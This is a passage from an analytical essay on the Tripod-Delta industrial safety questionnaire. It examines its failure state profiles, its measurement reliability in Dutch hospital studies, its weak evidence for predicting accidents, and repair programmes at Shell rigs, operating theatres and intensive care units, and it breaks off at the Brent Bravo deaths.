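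In the operating-theatre study by van Beuzekom and colleagues, which of two problems looked worse depended on what the scores were compared with. Staff at two Dutch university hospitals completed the scale, which runs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), before the researchers changed anything. The first hospital scored 2.59 on material resources, its second-worst result of eleven, and 2.67 on training. The second hospital scored 2.57 on material resources and 2.82 on training. Material resources were therefore the bigger problem at the first hospital when compared with its own training score, but training was the bigger problem when compared with the second hospital's scores. Both readings are reasonable, because both hospitals may have had poor equipment or the questions about equipment may have been harsh, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

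Cambon and colleagues explain a failure state profile by comparing the state of an operation to a marble on a rough plateau. If the marble rolls over the edge, there is an incident or an accident. Nobody can predict which direction it will roll. Latent failures push the marble and also change the shape of the plateau, so that the marble rolls off more easily. The profile describes the plateau, so a manager who reads that procedures are poor learns that many kinds of trouble are more likely, but not which accident will come next.

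The same answers can also produce a different chart. Cambon and colleagues selected about 900 questions from the database and linked them to 14 parts of a safety management system, such as emergency preparedness and management's commitment to its own safety policy. Ten Tripod questions, for example, contribute to one indicator of that commitment. They planned to compare the results with an audit of the documents to find parts of the system that were documented but didn't work in practice. In 2006 a French pilot plant was still testing the tool, and the published chart was for an imaginary company. The idea is sensible, but every question that counts under several headings makes the bars less independent of one another.

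### Shorter questionnaires and five-point answers

Tripod Delta Lite, the short version, has 75 yes/no questions. Van Schoten and colleagues adapted it for hospitals, and their version took 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, a full checklist with 20 questions on each of eleven types would take 44 to 59 minutes. Even with the short hospital version, 32 of the 626 participants stopped before answering half the questions.

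Asking 15 questions per type instead of 20 reduces precision only slightly. At a score of 30%, the standard error rises from 10 to 12 percentage points. Leaving out the six specific types is a much greater loss at a site with dangerous machinery.

For the hospital version, van Schoten and colleagues also replaced "yes" and "no" with five answers from "totally disagree" to "totally agree". Staff were asked to consider the past six months. The team scored each answer from 1 to 5, reversing some scores so that a higher number always meant more risk. They reversed a score by subtracting it from 6, so total agreement with a statement such as "there are always enough experienced staff" counts as 1. The score for each type is an average of these numbers. The hospital staff scored worst on procedures, at 2.89, and best on training, at 2.12.

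Five answer options give more information than two. On a yes/no question, a nurse who runs into an unclear instruction once in six months has to give the same "yes" as one who does so every day. But agreement doesn't necessarily reflect frequency, since someone who "totally agrees" that instructions are unclear may have met the problem more often or may just feel more strongly about it. Van Schoten and colleagues say that the changes left the questions' underlying assumptions intact. They also describe Tripod as using the staff's own perception of risk, which differs from the verifiable facts that Cambon and colleagues had in mind.

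Van Kampen and colleagues found a better solution for their later questionnaire. They too began with agreement and disagreement, but switched to asking how often something happens or to what extent, partly because people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Frequency answers keep the advantage of five grades and are still about events, so an auditor could check "often" against a log, at least roughly.

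Both later questionnaires also let people decline to answer. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, a worker who doesn't know whether anybody worked for 24 hours will probably say "no", and the site will look better than it is. Six adverse answers out of 20 make a score of 30%, but if five of the other answers are guesses of this kind, the score without them is six out of 15, or 40%. Van Schoten and colleagues treated "not applicable" as a missing answer, which could mean either that the respondent was unfamiliar with the matter or had no opinion. It would be better to separate the two, because if half a crew doesn't know where the emergency procedures are, that is a finding about the crew's training.

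### How a profile goes wrong

It is easy to guess which answers to yes/no questions about bad events will produce a good profile. A supervisor who wants one can tell the crew which answers head office would like, and changing three of 20 answers moves a score by 15 points, as much as the gap between procedures and training in the worked example. Anonymity protects a worker who wants to be honest, but it doesn't help if the whole crew expects to suffer for a bad result. The best protection is to check a few answers against rosters and maintenance records, which is possible only because the questions are about facts.

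Wording can distort a profile even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 30% of the true answers on two types are adverse, and people wrongly say "yes" to one in ten questions whose true answer is "no". If "yes" is the adverse answer to every question on the first type, its score rises to 37%. If "yes" is the favourable answer to every question on the second, its score falls to 27%, and the ten-point gap is due entirely to wording. With an equal mix of the two kinds of question, both types would score 32%. Van Schoten and colleagues saw a related pattern in their data, where staff agreed more readily with positive statements than with negative ones.

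Questions can also lead people by including an explanation. One statement in the hospital version is that necessary maintenance has been postponed because of high costs. A nurse may know that the maintenance is late but not why. Removing the reason would make the statement easier to judge, but it would then be a sign of poor maintenance management instead of incompatible goals. Some overlap between the types therefore comes from the questions themselves, because people often see the same event whichever type caused it.

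Questions can also go stale. When a company replaces an old control panel, somebody has to remove the question about it from the checklist. A site can also learn the questions, which is harder to notice. A manager who knows that the checklist mentions 24 hours without a break can end every shift after 23, and the answer will improve while the crew stays just as tired. Using new questions in every round prevents this but makes change harder to detect. At a score of around 30%, the results from two separate draws of 20 questions have to differ by about 28 percentage points before the change can be distinguished from chance. A company could keep half the questions and replace the other half. If only the answers to the old questions improve, the site has probably fixed the specific things they ask about without fixing the underlying weakness.

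All these problems get worse when a company uses the profiles to rank its sites. A ranking gives managers a reason to coach their crews, and it penalises sites where people speak openly. It also requires a single number, which hides how scores vary between failure types. A site that scores 30% on all eleven types has the same average as one that scores 25% on ten types and 80% on defences, but the second has an urgent problem. A good overall figure can also be badly misleading. A few weeks before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the plant's safety scores were 30% better than the average for US refineries.

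Van Schoten and colleagues advise against using the scores on incompatible goals to compare hospital departments, because most departments have too few staff for a dependable result. This uncertainty is acceptable when a site manager uses the profile to choose what to examine next, since a closer look at the worst two or three types will show whether the problem is real. A department ranked near the bottom in a comparison may never be checked this way.

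## How well the profile measures a workplace and predicts accidents

A profile can fail as a measurement if the questions under one heading have little to do with each other, if the scores don't distinguish one workplace from another, or if a bad score has no connection with later accidents. Studies in Dutch hospitals give fairly good evidence about the questions and the differences between workplaces. The evidence about accidents is much thinner, although Reason had said that the whole idea of latent failures depended on it.

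The most thorough test of the measurement is the hospital study by van Schoten and colleagues. Between December 2011 and March 2012, they invited all 1,015 staff of 13 departments in two hospitals, and 626 people (62%) took part. The team analysed 594 questionnaires, excluding those from people who stopped early. Ten departments were in a general hospital whose director had decided that every department should take part. The other three were in an academic hospital and had volunteered.

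Groeneweg, who helped develop Tripod, also helped design this study and advised on the analysis, and the Tripod Foundation shares the copyright in the questionnaire. These ties are a reason for some caution about the paper's favourable conclusions, but they also make its several unfavourable figures more believable. The table gives the main results for the five types in the hospital version.

| Type | Reliability for individuals | Reliability for departments | Share of variance between departments |
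|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 0.87 | 0.68 | 6.4% |
| Training | 0.83 | 0.70 | 6.9% |
| Communication | 0.79 | 0.71 | 7.6% |
| Incompatible goals | 0.80 | 0.55 | 3.7% |
| Organisation | 0.78 | 0.73 | 8.5% |

### Whether the questions agree

The reliability for individuals measures how consistent people's scores would be if they were asked different questions of the same kind. If each person answered another 15 such questions on procedures, the old and new scores would correlate at about 0.87. Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 and call anything above 0.80 high, so all five types are acceptable.

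A total can be this reliable even when any two questions agree only weakly. If k questions have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their total is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With 15 questions, a reliability between 0.78 and 0.87 requires an average correlation of only 0.19 to 0.31. The operating-theatre scale of van Beuzekom and colleagues reaches similar reliabilities, from 0.74 to 0.84, with three to six questions per factor, so its questions must correlate more strongly, at about 0.36 to 0.57 on average.

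The weaker agreement in Tripod is not necessarily a fault. A wrong number in the telephone directory and a cancelled meeting are both signs of poor communication, but neither causes the other. Answers to questions that cover many aspects of a type will agree less than answers to five nearly identical questions, but the broader questions will miss fewer problems.

It is harder to explain why the answers agree. A nurse who is fed up with the hospital may answer every question gloomily, and the resulting total would be reliable without measuring any particular latent failure. The questionnaire also grouped the questions on each type of failure, which makes it easy for an attitude to carry over from one answer to the next. Van Schoten and colleagues suggest testing this in future by mixing the questions.

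Correlations between the types point to the same problem. Among individuals, they range from 0.40 (procedures and training) to 0.75 (incompatible goals and organisation). Among departments, they range from 0.29 to 0.83 (communication and organisation). At 0.83, the two scores share about 69% of their variance, so a department that does worse than others on one will usually do worse on the other.

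Some of this pattern may be real. A badly run department could easily have poor communication, conflicting goals and useless procedures all at once, as Tripod's causal model predicts. But general discontent would produce the same pattern, and a questionnaire alone can't separate the two explanations. Checking answers against rosters and records would help, because what a roster shows doesn't depend on how staff feel.

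The department correlations are also very uncertain because there are only 13 departments. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 is about 0.51 to 0.95. The paper describes all the correlations as statistically significant, but a standard test with 13 departments requires a correlation of about 0.55, so 0.29 appears too low.

Questions can also agree well and still be scored the wrong way round. The ILO Encyclopaedia prints a scoring key for its 20 sample questions on communication, in which each desired answer earns a point. According to the key, a workplace earns a point if extreme noise makes it hard for people to understand each other, and misses one if the office managers stayed for at least four hours on their last site visit. Swapping the two desired answers would make both sensible, so this is probably a printing error. Under the printed key, a quiet site with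 attentive managers loses 10 percentage points.

A third entry in the key counts a suggestion box as a bad sign. That may be right if people need a box only when they can't talk to their manager, but one could equally argue that a box is a good sign. The article says that "extensive validation tests" have shown every question in the database to be valid, but it gives no figures, which readers would need to judge a question like this one.

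### Whether the scores tell workplaces apart

To compare departments, a company needs scores that differ more between departments than among colleagues in the same one. Van Schoten and colleagues tested for this with ecometrics, a statistical method for measuring a group through its members' answers. It divides the variation in the answers into parts that come from the questions, the people and the departments.

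On procedures, the variance between people in the same department was 0.241 and the variance between departments was 0.016, so differences between departments accounted for about 6% of the total. Two people from different departments typically differed by only about 3% more than two people from the same one.

The paper's abstract describes this as sufficient clustering, but its results section describes the effects as relatively small. The results section is more accurate, since the paper's description of its methods gives 20% as a moderate share. The variance between departments differed significantly from zero only for communication and organisation.

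Van Schoten and colleagues consider three explanations. The departments may have been similar, perhaps because each hospital had the same policies in every department. The staff may have varied unusually widely in their answers, but the team found no sign of that. Or the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect differences. Two hospitals are too few to tell whether the departments were similar or the questionnaire was too insensitive.

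The wording of the hospital version's questions makes it more likely that the questionnaire is poor at detecting differences between departments. One statement is that unclear procedures sometimes force the respondent to use their own discretion, and two nurses with the same manual can honestly disagree about that. The original Tripod-Delta asks more factual questions, and employees must also explain their answers, according to the ILO article. Its results should therefore depend less on who answers, and differences between workplaces could account for a larger share of the variation than in the hospital version. Giving both kinds of question to the same departments would be a fairly inexpensive way to test this.

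The small differences between departments are a good reason to stop ranking them, but they don't show whether the cause is individual or organisational. A weakness that every department shares doesn't make them differ. If a central office writes bad procedures for every ward, for example, the remedy is in that office. Van Schoten and colleagues cite the small differences when they advise hospitals to direct improvements at individuals throughout the hospital, but that advice doesn't follow from these results.

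Van Beuzekom and colleagues' comparison of two operating theatres gave similar results. Before any intervention, staff at the first hospital gave significantly worse scores than staff at the second on three of eleven factors: communication, training, and planning and coordination. Even if the hospitals were identical, eleven comparisons would produce an average of about one false positive in every two such studies. Only the difference in communication remains significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

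The two hospitals averaged 2.43 and 2.61 on the four-point scale, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.41. If one employee from each hospital were picked at random, the one from the worse hospital would have the better score about 38% of the time. So the scale can detect a difference between two groups of about 80 to 110 people, but a single employee's answers are weak evidence of which hospital they came from.

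### How many people have to answer

A department's score becomes more reliable as more of its staff respond, because individual differences average out. The score's reliability is B / (B + W / n), where B is the variance between departments, W is the variance among people within them, and n is the number of respondents.

For procedures with 75 respondents, the formula gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.241 / 75), or about 0.83. Van Schoten and colleagues report 0.82. The formula's result is slightly higher because it leaves out the noise in each person's 15 answers. An individual reliability of 0.87 implies that this noise adds about 0.036 to W, which lowers the result to between 0.81 and 0.82, depending on rounding. The table shows their figures for three of the types.

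| Respondents in the department | Procedures | Organisation | Incompatible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Few hospital departments are large enough for the lower rows. The orthopaedic department had 16 respondents and the surgical department 26. Only the thorax centre, with 131, certainly had the 75 needed for an acceptable score on incompatible goals. Neurology is listed with 92, but van Schoten and colleagues note that this figure combines departments in both hospitals.

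Reliability is easier to interpret as a difference between scores. If two departments have 40 respondents each, their scores on procedures must differ by about 0.23 on the five-point scale before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The best and worst of the 13 departments differed by only 0.41, so a manager could tell the extremes apart but couldn't distinguish most of the departments in between.

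The formula assumes that respondents' errors are independent, so it doesn't hold if a supervisor has told everyone what to answer. A small department may also have nobody left to ask. If all 16 members of a crew respond, the score covers everything the crew reports, but it still depends on who happens to work there.

### Differences between companies

Different companies should be easier to tell apart than departments of the same hospital. A table in the ILO article provides a rough check. It converts scores on the 20 communication questions into percentiles, based on May 1995 data from employees of more than 250 organisations in Western Europe, in industries ranging from chemicals to construction. In this version a higher score is better.

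The scores in the table vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. An organisation that gives the desired answer to 40% of the questions is at the 22nd percentile, one with 50% is in the middle, and one with 60% is at the 69th percentile.

Part of this spread comes from the choice of questions. Near the middle of the scale, a score from 20 random questions has a standard error of about 11 points, or a variance of about 125. The total variance is about 317, which leaves roughly 60% for real differences and gives a single set of 20 answers on one type a reliability of about 0.6.

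This estimate is rough. It assumes that the percentiles describe single sets of answers, and the true reliability is probably somewhat higher because the developers balance their checklists for difficulty. But the sample includes very different industries, and reliability would be lower within one industry, where companies differ less. Even so, the estimate suggests that the yes/no questions distinguish between companies more reliably than the hospital version distinguished between departments.

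A reliability of 0.6 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about rank. With other questions, an organisation exactly in the middle could easily score 11 points higher or lower, which would place it anywhere from about the 21st to the 70th percentile. In the ILO article, a score of 70 means a place among the best 30% of comparable organisations, but a different set of questions might have given the same organisation a very different rank.

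### Whether accidents follow bad profiles

None of this shows that a bad profile is a sign of danger. Van Schoten and colleagues conclude that the hospital version is suitable for analysing risks in advance, but they collected no data on accidents or harm to patients. They relied on 14 nurses and researchers to judge the questionnaire's content. The rest of their evidence concerns the consistency of the answers, and a questionnaire can produce consistent answers without measuring risk.

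The developers tested the profile's validity on North Sea gas platforms. Hudson presented the test in The Hague in the early 1990s, with Reason, Wagenaar and Groeneweg among his co-authors. In 1992 Wagenaar claimed that analyses of accident data showed a high correlation between poor profile scores and the situations in which accidents occur. A handbook for the chemical industry repeats this claim but does not give the number of sites, the number of accidents or the size of the correlation.

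Later descriptions make stronger claims but give no more detail. Cambon and colleagues, again including Groeneweg, say that "extensive field studies" have shown the failure types to be valid for all industrial applications, citing Groeneweg's book. They also compared 21 methods of assessing organisations, with validation as one of the criteria, and chose Tripod-Delta as the most suitable for their purpose. None of this shows how much more often accidents happen at sites with bad profiles. For now, Wagenaar's claim is best treated as the developers' own report that their data supported the method.

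A high correlation is also surprising because luck affects accident counts. Suppose that sites have two accidents a year on average, and that their true averages differ with a standard deviation of one. The true averages then have a variance of 1 and luck adds a variance of 2, so only a third of the variation in one year's counts reflects real differences between sites. If the profile has a reliability of 0.7 and measurement error is its only flaw, its correlation with those counts will be only √(0.33 × 0.7), or 0.48. With five years of counts, this maximum rises to 0.71.

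A high correlation is therefore possible if the researchers combined several years of accidents. But it can also arise because the two measures aren't independent. A crew that has just had an accident knows what was wrong with the procedures and will say so in its answers, so an accident can cause a bad profile. And if an investigator rates the workplace after an accident, looking for latent failures to explain it, the score will almost certainly be poor. In both cases the correlation would be real but wouldn't help predict accidents.

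The operating-theatre study provides a little contrary evidence. Van Beuzekom and colleagues also asked staff how often errors, near misses and accidents occurred in their department, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). The first hospital scored 3.97 and the second 3.98, although the first had worse scores on communication, planning and training. If those failures contribute to incidents, one would expect the first hospital to have a higher incident score.

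This is weak evidence against a link. The comparison covered only two hospitals, their profiles differed modestly, and the figures are impressions rather than counts. Staff in the second hospital were also older and had been in their jobs longer, so they may have noticed more incidents or remembered ones from further back.

A better study would collect the profiles first, hide them from the people who record accidents, and then compare accidents per hour worked between sites with bad profiles and the rest. This is feasible for ordinary accidents because a large oil company has enough sites. If sites with bad profiles average two accidents a year and the others average one, a study that follows about 24 sites in each group for a year has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

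This isn't feasible for disasters. If the rates are one in 25 years and one in 50 years, the same calculation requires nearly 1,200 sites in each group. Researchers would have to use minor accidents as a substitute and assume that both kinds have the same causes. That assumption is risky, because the Texas City refinery had excellent safety scores shortly before the explosion there.

The ILO article contains a prediction that such a study could test. It compares a hypothetical organisation that has very good hardware, housekeeping and defences, but is below average on procedures, incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions, with one that is exactly average on everything. According to the article, the second is safer, although a traditional audit would probably rate the first higher. This follows from Tripod's model, in which the bad conditions keep producing errors that the equipment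 has to stop. But it also depends on how much protection good defences give, which can't be determined from the model alone and would require accident figures.

### Latent failures where no accident happens

The most serious objection to the approach is that latent failures are everywhere. An investigator who looks for bad procedures and conflicting goals after an accident will find them, but might have found just as many at a neighbouring site that had no accident. The 1987 shipping study had this weakness because it included no voyages without accidents.

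The ILO article's percentile table supports the premise. Half of the organisations in the sample scored 50% or less on communication, meaning they gave the unwanted answer to at least half the questions they answered. Lost messages and pointless meetings were normal. If the presence of a latent failure were enough for a warning, the warning would have applied to nearly every company in Western Europe.

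Tripod-Delta partly answers the objection that no site is free of problems. It scores how many signs of a failure there are and compares the result with the industry average, so it can still show that a site is worse than normal. But a relative score doesn't show how safe a site is. About half the companies in any industry will score below the middle, however safe the industry is. According to the article, a score of 100 means only that an organisation is the best in its industry, which may still be a dangerous one, and not that it has the problem fully under control.

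Cambon and colleagues argue instead that the aim is control rather than prediction. They extend their picture of a marble on a plateau. In a resilient organisation, the marble rests in a hollow and rolls back after a disturbance. In an organisation without resilience, it rests on a hump, and once disturbed it gathers speed and rolls over the edge. A large enough push can send the marble over the edge even from the hollow, so good companies will sometimes have accidents. Managers can't foresee these disturbances, but they can make the organisation more resilient to them.

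This is a reasonable defence against a critic who points to one bad site that had no accident, or one good site that did, but evidence about groups of sites is still needed. If the profile measures how vulnerable an organisation is to accidents, a hundred organisations with bad profiles should have more accidents over the years than a hundred with good ones. If they don't, the profile is measuring something other than vulnerability.

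Medicine has the same problem with high blood pressure. Most people who have it will not have a stroke this year, and some people with normal blood pressure will. Doctors treat high blood pressure without knowing which patients will benefit, because trials have shown that treatment prevents strokes. To defend Tripod in the same way, its supporters need intervention studies showing that repairing a failure type reduces accidents.

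Some repairs are worth making without proof that the profile predicts accidents. If a survey shows that a compressor's manual describes the wrong control panel, the company should correct the manual regardless. Proof matters more when the repair is expensive, such as reorganising a department because it scored poorly for organisation. The same money could buy gas detectors, so the company should know what safety benefit to expect from the reorganisation.

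### How often a warning would be right

Even a profile that does predict accidents will be wrong about most of the sites it flags, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company has 100 sites, five of which will have a serious accident in the coming years. If the profile flags 80% of those five and 30% of the other 95, it will flag four sites that have a serious accident and 28 or 29 that don't.

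| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No serious accident | 28.5 | 66.5 | 95 |
| Total | 32.5 | 67.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 32.5 flagged sites, or about 12%, will have the accident. For half of the flagged sites to have it, the profile could wrongly flag only about 4% of the safe sites, and there is no evidence that a questionnaire of this kind can be that accurate.

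The same profile would still be very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The risk is about 12% at a flagged site, roughly eight times the 1.5% risk at the others. If the company can thoroughly inspect only a third of its sites, choosing them at random would cover fewer than two of the five future accidents on average, while using the profile would cover four. The inspections would prevent accidents only if the inspectors found the weakness and the company repaired it.

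The figures of 80% and 30% favor the profile. If it flagged only 40% of the sites that will have an accident, and still 30% of the rest, then 2 of 30.5 flagged sites would have one, a risk of 6.6% compared with 5% for a site chosen at random. The survey would then hardly be worth its cost as a guide for inspectors. The published studies of Tripod don't show which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

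A company would also have trouble telling from its own records whether the profile predicts accidents. Even if the profile flagged four of the five sites, choosing the same number of sites at random would include at least four of them about 4% of the time. If the company repaired what the profile revealed, it would prevent some of the predicted accidents, so a successful programme could make the profile look like a poor predictor.

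## From profile to repairs, and what the repairs achieved

Once managers have a failure state profile, they choose the two or three types with the worst scores, find the decisions behind them, assign someone to change those decisions, and survey the workplace again later. *TRIPOD DELTA* (1998), a paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes the aim as helping a company control its business process, with less attention to the individual worker or to past accidents.

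### From a bad score to a changed decision

Few managers have the time or money to repair all eleven failure types at once, and a profile is too imprecise to rank the middle ones, so it makes sense to start with the longest bars. A long bar shows only the type of weakness. Managers still have to ask the crew what led to the adverse answers and trace the explanation up the organization until they reach a decision that somebody could make differently.

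Suppose hardware is the worst failure type on a gas platform, and the crew explain that they keep waiting for a torque wrench because one of the platform's two broke in the spring. The supervisor should order a new one, but this only fixes a symptom, and by autumn the crew may be waiting for a gas meter or a hoist instead. If managers ask why the wrench took months to arrive, they may find that the onshore purchasing office places small orders once a quarter to save on freight, and that nobody there knows which jobs are on hold. To fix the failure type itself, they have to change how the company buys tools. They could let supervisors order anything below a set price directly, and keep a spare of each tool the crew can't work without, so that a broken gas meter or hoist wouldn't cause the same delay.

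Risktec, a consultancy that uses the Tripod tools with its clients, writes in *Accidents waiting to happen* that an improvement in one failure type should also spread through the organisation and prevent incidents elsewhere. In the example, only platforms that buy their tools through the same office would benefit.

The person assigned an action must have authority over the decision that needs to change. A platform manager with no say in purchasing policy will respond to a bad hardware score by buying wrenches, because that is all he can do. The action also needs a deadline and a measure of success independent of the survey, such as the number of jobs crews postpone each month for lack of a tool.

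The second survey can easily come too early. If the new purchasing rule starts on 1 March and the crew answers questions on 1 May about the past six months, four of those months fall before the change. Managers should wait until the whole survey period falls after the repair, or ask about a shorter one. It also helps to survey a similar site that has not changed anything, because scores can change for reasons unrelated to the repair.

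### Shell's use of Tripod-Delta

Published accounts of Tripod-Delta at Shell describe individual projects, such as the desert drilling rigs, the North Sea gas platforms and Wagenaar's two production platforms. They don't report how many sites Shell surveyed, how many it surveyed again, or what it repaired between surveys, so it is hard to judge how far the method spread within the company.

*Winning hearts and minds* makes the most specific claim about results, that four drilling rigs working for NAM had 30% fewer accidents in the six months after they used Tripod-Delta. The article cites papers by users of the method, including one from the first international Tripod symposium in 1999. It does not give the number of accidents, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on that number. If the rigs had ten accidents before the survey and seven after it, the drop could easily be luck.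 With no change in risk, seven or fewer of the 17 accidents would happen in the second period 31% of the time. If they had 100 accidents and then 70, luck would produce a drop at least that large only about 1% of the time, but 100 accidents in six months would be a lot for four rigs unless the count included very minor injuries.

Even a fall too large to be luck could have other causes. A company may have chosen these rigs because they had just had a bad period, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. The weather also differs between halves of the year. Six months is a short time to trace a failure type to a decision, change the decision and see the effect on accidents. Some early improvement may come from the attention a survey brings, which can fade. A comparison with similar NAM rigs that did not use Tripod-Delta over the same months would have dealt with most of these objections.

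The article also puts the cost of Tripod-Delta at 25% of a traditional audit's. This is plausible, since a questionnaire takes less of an expert's time than an inspection. But a manager would also want to know what the repairs cost, and whether the cheaper method finds the problems that matter most.

Later evidence of use comes mostly from outside Shell. Risktec lists Tripod-Delta among its tools in an undated article. The article mentions "well over 10 years" of research, so it is unlikely to be earlier than the late 1990s. The French pilot plant and the Dutch hospitals used shortened or adapted versions between 2006 and 2012. It is unclear whether Shell still carries out the full survey.

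### Repairs in an operating theatre

The closest study of the whole cycle took place in a hospital. Van Beuzekom and colleagues surveyed the operating-theatre staff of two Dutch university hospitals with the Leiden scale, carried out repairs in one, kept the other as a control, and surveyed both again after a year and a half. About 60% of the staff answered each time, but only 62 people in the hospital with repairs and 40 in the control completed both surveys.

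Judging by the scores, the candidates for repair were communication, material resources, training, planning and staffing. The researchers wanted staff to feel involved, so they narrowed these to the three factors behind most of the problems staff had written about in their own words: training, material resources and staffing. This left out communication, although it had the lowest score of all eleven factors.

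For material resources, the hospital inventoried and standardised its surgical and anaesthetic equipment. It replaced old or awkward devices, bought missing items and wrote manuals in a uniform format. For training, all staff learned to use the equipment. For staffing, the hospital tried to make the work more attractive so that fewer nurses would leave. It held staff meetings at least monthly, gave nurses more say over their work, assigned coaches to trainees and trained more of them. Alongside these repairs, it opened an electronic incident-reporting system and sent out a monthly newsletter about the reports.

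The table shows the average scores of the people who answered twice. A higher score is better in the first three rows and worse in the last row. The last column shows how much more the score changed in the first hospital than in the control.

| | Hospital with repairs | Control hospital | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material resources | 2.60 to 2.73 | 2.51 to 2.50 | +0.14 |
| Staffing | 2.70 to 2.81 | 2.72 to 2.58 | +0.25 |
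| Training | 2.72 to 2.80 | 2.77 to 2.74 | +0.11 |
| Perceived incidents | 3.93 to 3.53 | 3.96 to 3.88 | −0.32 |

After adjusting for earlier scores, age, gender and time in the job, van Beuzekom and colleagues found significant effects on material resources, staffing and perceived incidents, but not on training. They tested for four expected improvements, which raised the chance of a false positive. With a correction for this, the effects on material resources and staffing remain significant, but the effect on perceived incidents does not.

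More than half of the difference on staffing comes from the control hospital, where the score fell by 0.14. Something may have gone wrong there, such as several experienced nurses leaving at once, which would make the repairs in the other hospital look more effective than they were. With only one hospital in each group, the effect of the repairs can't be separated from whatever else happened in either hospital. Staff turnover provides some evidence from outside the questionnaire. It fell from 9.4% to 5.1% a year in the hospital that made the repairs, though the researchers attribute only part of this fall to their programme because turnover also depends on the labour market.

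They suggest that the training may have failed because it addressed only a symptom. Staff learned to use the current equipment, but the hospital did not change how it decides who needs training, and several questions on the scale concern that process. This is a good example of the risk in the second step of the cycle, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. Training gained 0.11 and material resources 0.14, a very small difference between the repair that failed and the one that worked. Among everyone who answered, including people who took part only once, the training score rose by 0.14 in the first hospital and did not change in the control. The programme may have helped training about as much as equipment, but the study was too small to show it.

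Communication, which the hospital had not tried to improve, became slightly worse, going from 2.48 to 2.35. The researchers tentatively suggest that staff had become more alert to safety and so noticed more communication problems. If they are right, a successful programme can produce a worse score, which makes a second profile harder to interpret.

### More reports, and the same number of technical incidents

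The hospital's incident reports rose from 250 in the year before the programme to 629 in the year after it. The share that the researchers classified as technical fell significantly, from 8.8% to 3.7%, but the number of technical incidents barely changed, from about 22 to about 23. The researchers present the smaller share as support for the repair of material resources and conclude that reported incidents fell in the relevant categories.

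| Main cause | Reports in the year before | Reports in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 202 | 528 |
| Technical | 22 | 23 |
| Organisational | 24 | 68 |
| Patient-related | 2 | 6 |

(The published percentages for the second year add up to slightly less than 100, so four reports are missing from the last column.)

The number of technical incidents barely changed. Their share of all reports fell because the other reports rose from 228 to 606, and the significance test applies only to the share. These figures do not show that better equipment led to fewer technical incidents.

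They don't rule it out either. The new system made reporting easier, and most of the extra reports were about near misses and errors, which staff had probably not bothered to report before. If staff's willingness to report technical problems had risen as much, the same number of problems as before would have produced about 58 reports. Only 23 arrived, which would mean that technical problems fell by about 60%. But people may always have reported most equipment failures, because a broken device needs a repair anyway. In that case reports could not have risen much, and 23 means that nothing improved. The study did not measure how readily staff reported each kind of incident before and after the change, so it can't settle which explanation is right. It also gives no incident reports from the control hospital.

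Van Beuzekom and colleagues believe that the overall rise reflects more reporting rather than more danger. This is reasonable, since increasing the number of reports was one of the programme's goals and staff thought that incidents had become less frequent. But because the hospital set out to collect more reports, it can't use their number to tell whether it became safer. To measure whether equipment problems had decreased, it could have counted something that staff record whether or not they care about safety, such as operations that start late because an instrument is missing.

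The perceived incident rate is therefore the study's main evidence that the repairs made patients safer. It fell by about half a standard deviation more than in the control hospital, which is a sizeable change in opinion. But the respondents had attended a safety symposium, received a monthly safety newsletter and seen new equipment arrive, so they had reasons to think safety was improving whether or not it was.

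### Team training in intensive care

A controlled trial in six Dutch intensive care units shows how far opinions and outcomes can differ. It tested crew resource management, a form of team training that airlines developed in the early 1980s, when investigators found that unsafe flights were often due to poor teamwork and communication rather than a lack of technical knowledge. Kemper and colleagues published the trial's design in advance. Three units trained all their staff in two-day classes and then set up a team to carry out the staff's ideas for improvement. The researchers paired each of them with a similar unit that had no training. They did not assign the training randomly. The trained units wanted it and could pay for it, which may have made them more willing to change than the units they were paired with.

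The plan included a shortened Tripod survey, with 28 of the 75 questions on the five general failure types. Staff would answer "yes", "no" or "do not know" about their experiences over the past six months. Other questionnaires covered attitudes, safety culture and job satisfaction. Observers would follow staff for half an hour at a time and count how often they, for example, asked for input or expressed a concern. Hospital records would show what happened to the patients.

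*Crew resource management training in the intensive care unit* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff liked the training very much and rated its topics 4.47 out of 5 for relevance and usefulness. Three months later, they rated its effect on their awareness and daily work at 2.71. Trained staff reported safer behaviour, more open handling of errors and higher job satisfaction than staff in the control units. But in 1,006 observations, the researchers found no effect on how staff communicated. Among 8,027 patients, they found no effect on length of stay, readmission within 24 hours or deaths in the unit.

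McCulloch (2016), a surgeon at Oxford, wrote in an editorial that the trial was a high-quality study and that its finding of "no evident clinical benefit" was consistent with other recent research. But the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. If 10% of patients normally die in intensive care, a study of this size would reliably detect a fall to about 6% but could easily miss a fall to 8%. The researchers had also planned to count complications, but the new national register of complications was not yet dependable enough.

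The trial did not test Tripod, because the trained units did not choose their repairs from a failure state profile and the results include no scores from the Tripod questions. It is still relevant because trained staff reported safer behaviour while observers saw no change. The fall in perceived incidents in the operating theatre was also self-reported, and nobody observed the staff there. The trial also gives reason for caution about the claim from the four NAM rigs. Safety culture scores rose in both the trained and control units, and without the control units the researchers could have mistaken the rise for an effect of the training.

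### Known faults on Brent Bravo

Better evidence about repairs would not help a company that finds a weakness but fails to repair it. On 11 September 2003, Sean McCue and Keith Moncrieff died on Brent Bravo, a Shell platform in the North Sea, after liquid hydrocarbons escaped from a corroded pipe inside one of its concrete legs. In April 2005 a court fined Shell £900,000 after the company admitted breaching three health and safety regulations (BBC News, *Shell fined £900,000 over deaths*, 2005). A fatal accident inquiry, which in Scotland establishes the circumstances of a death, followed between October 2005 and January 2006.

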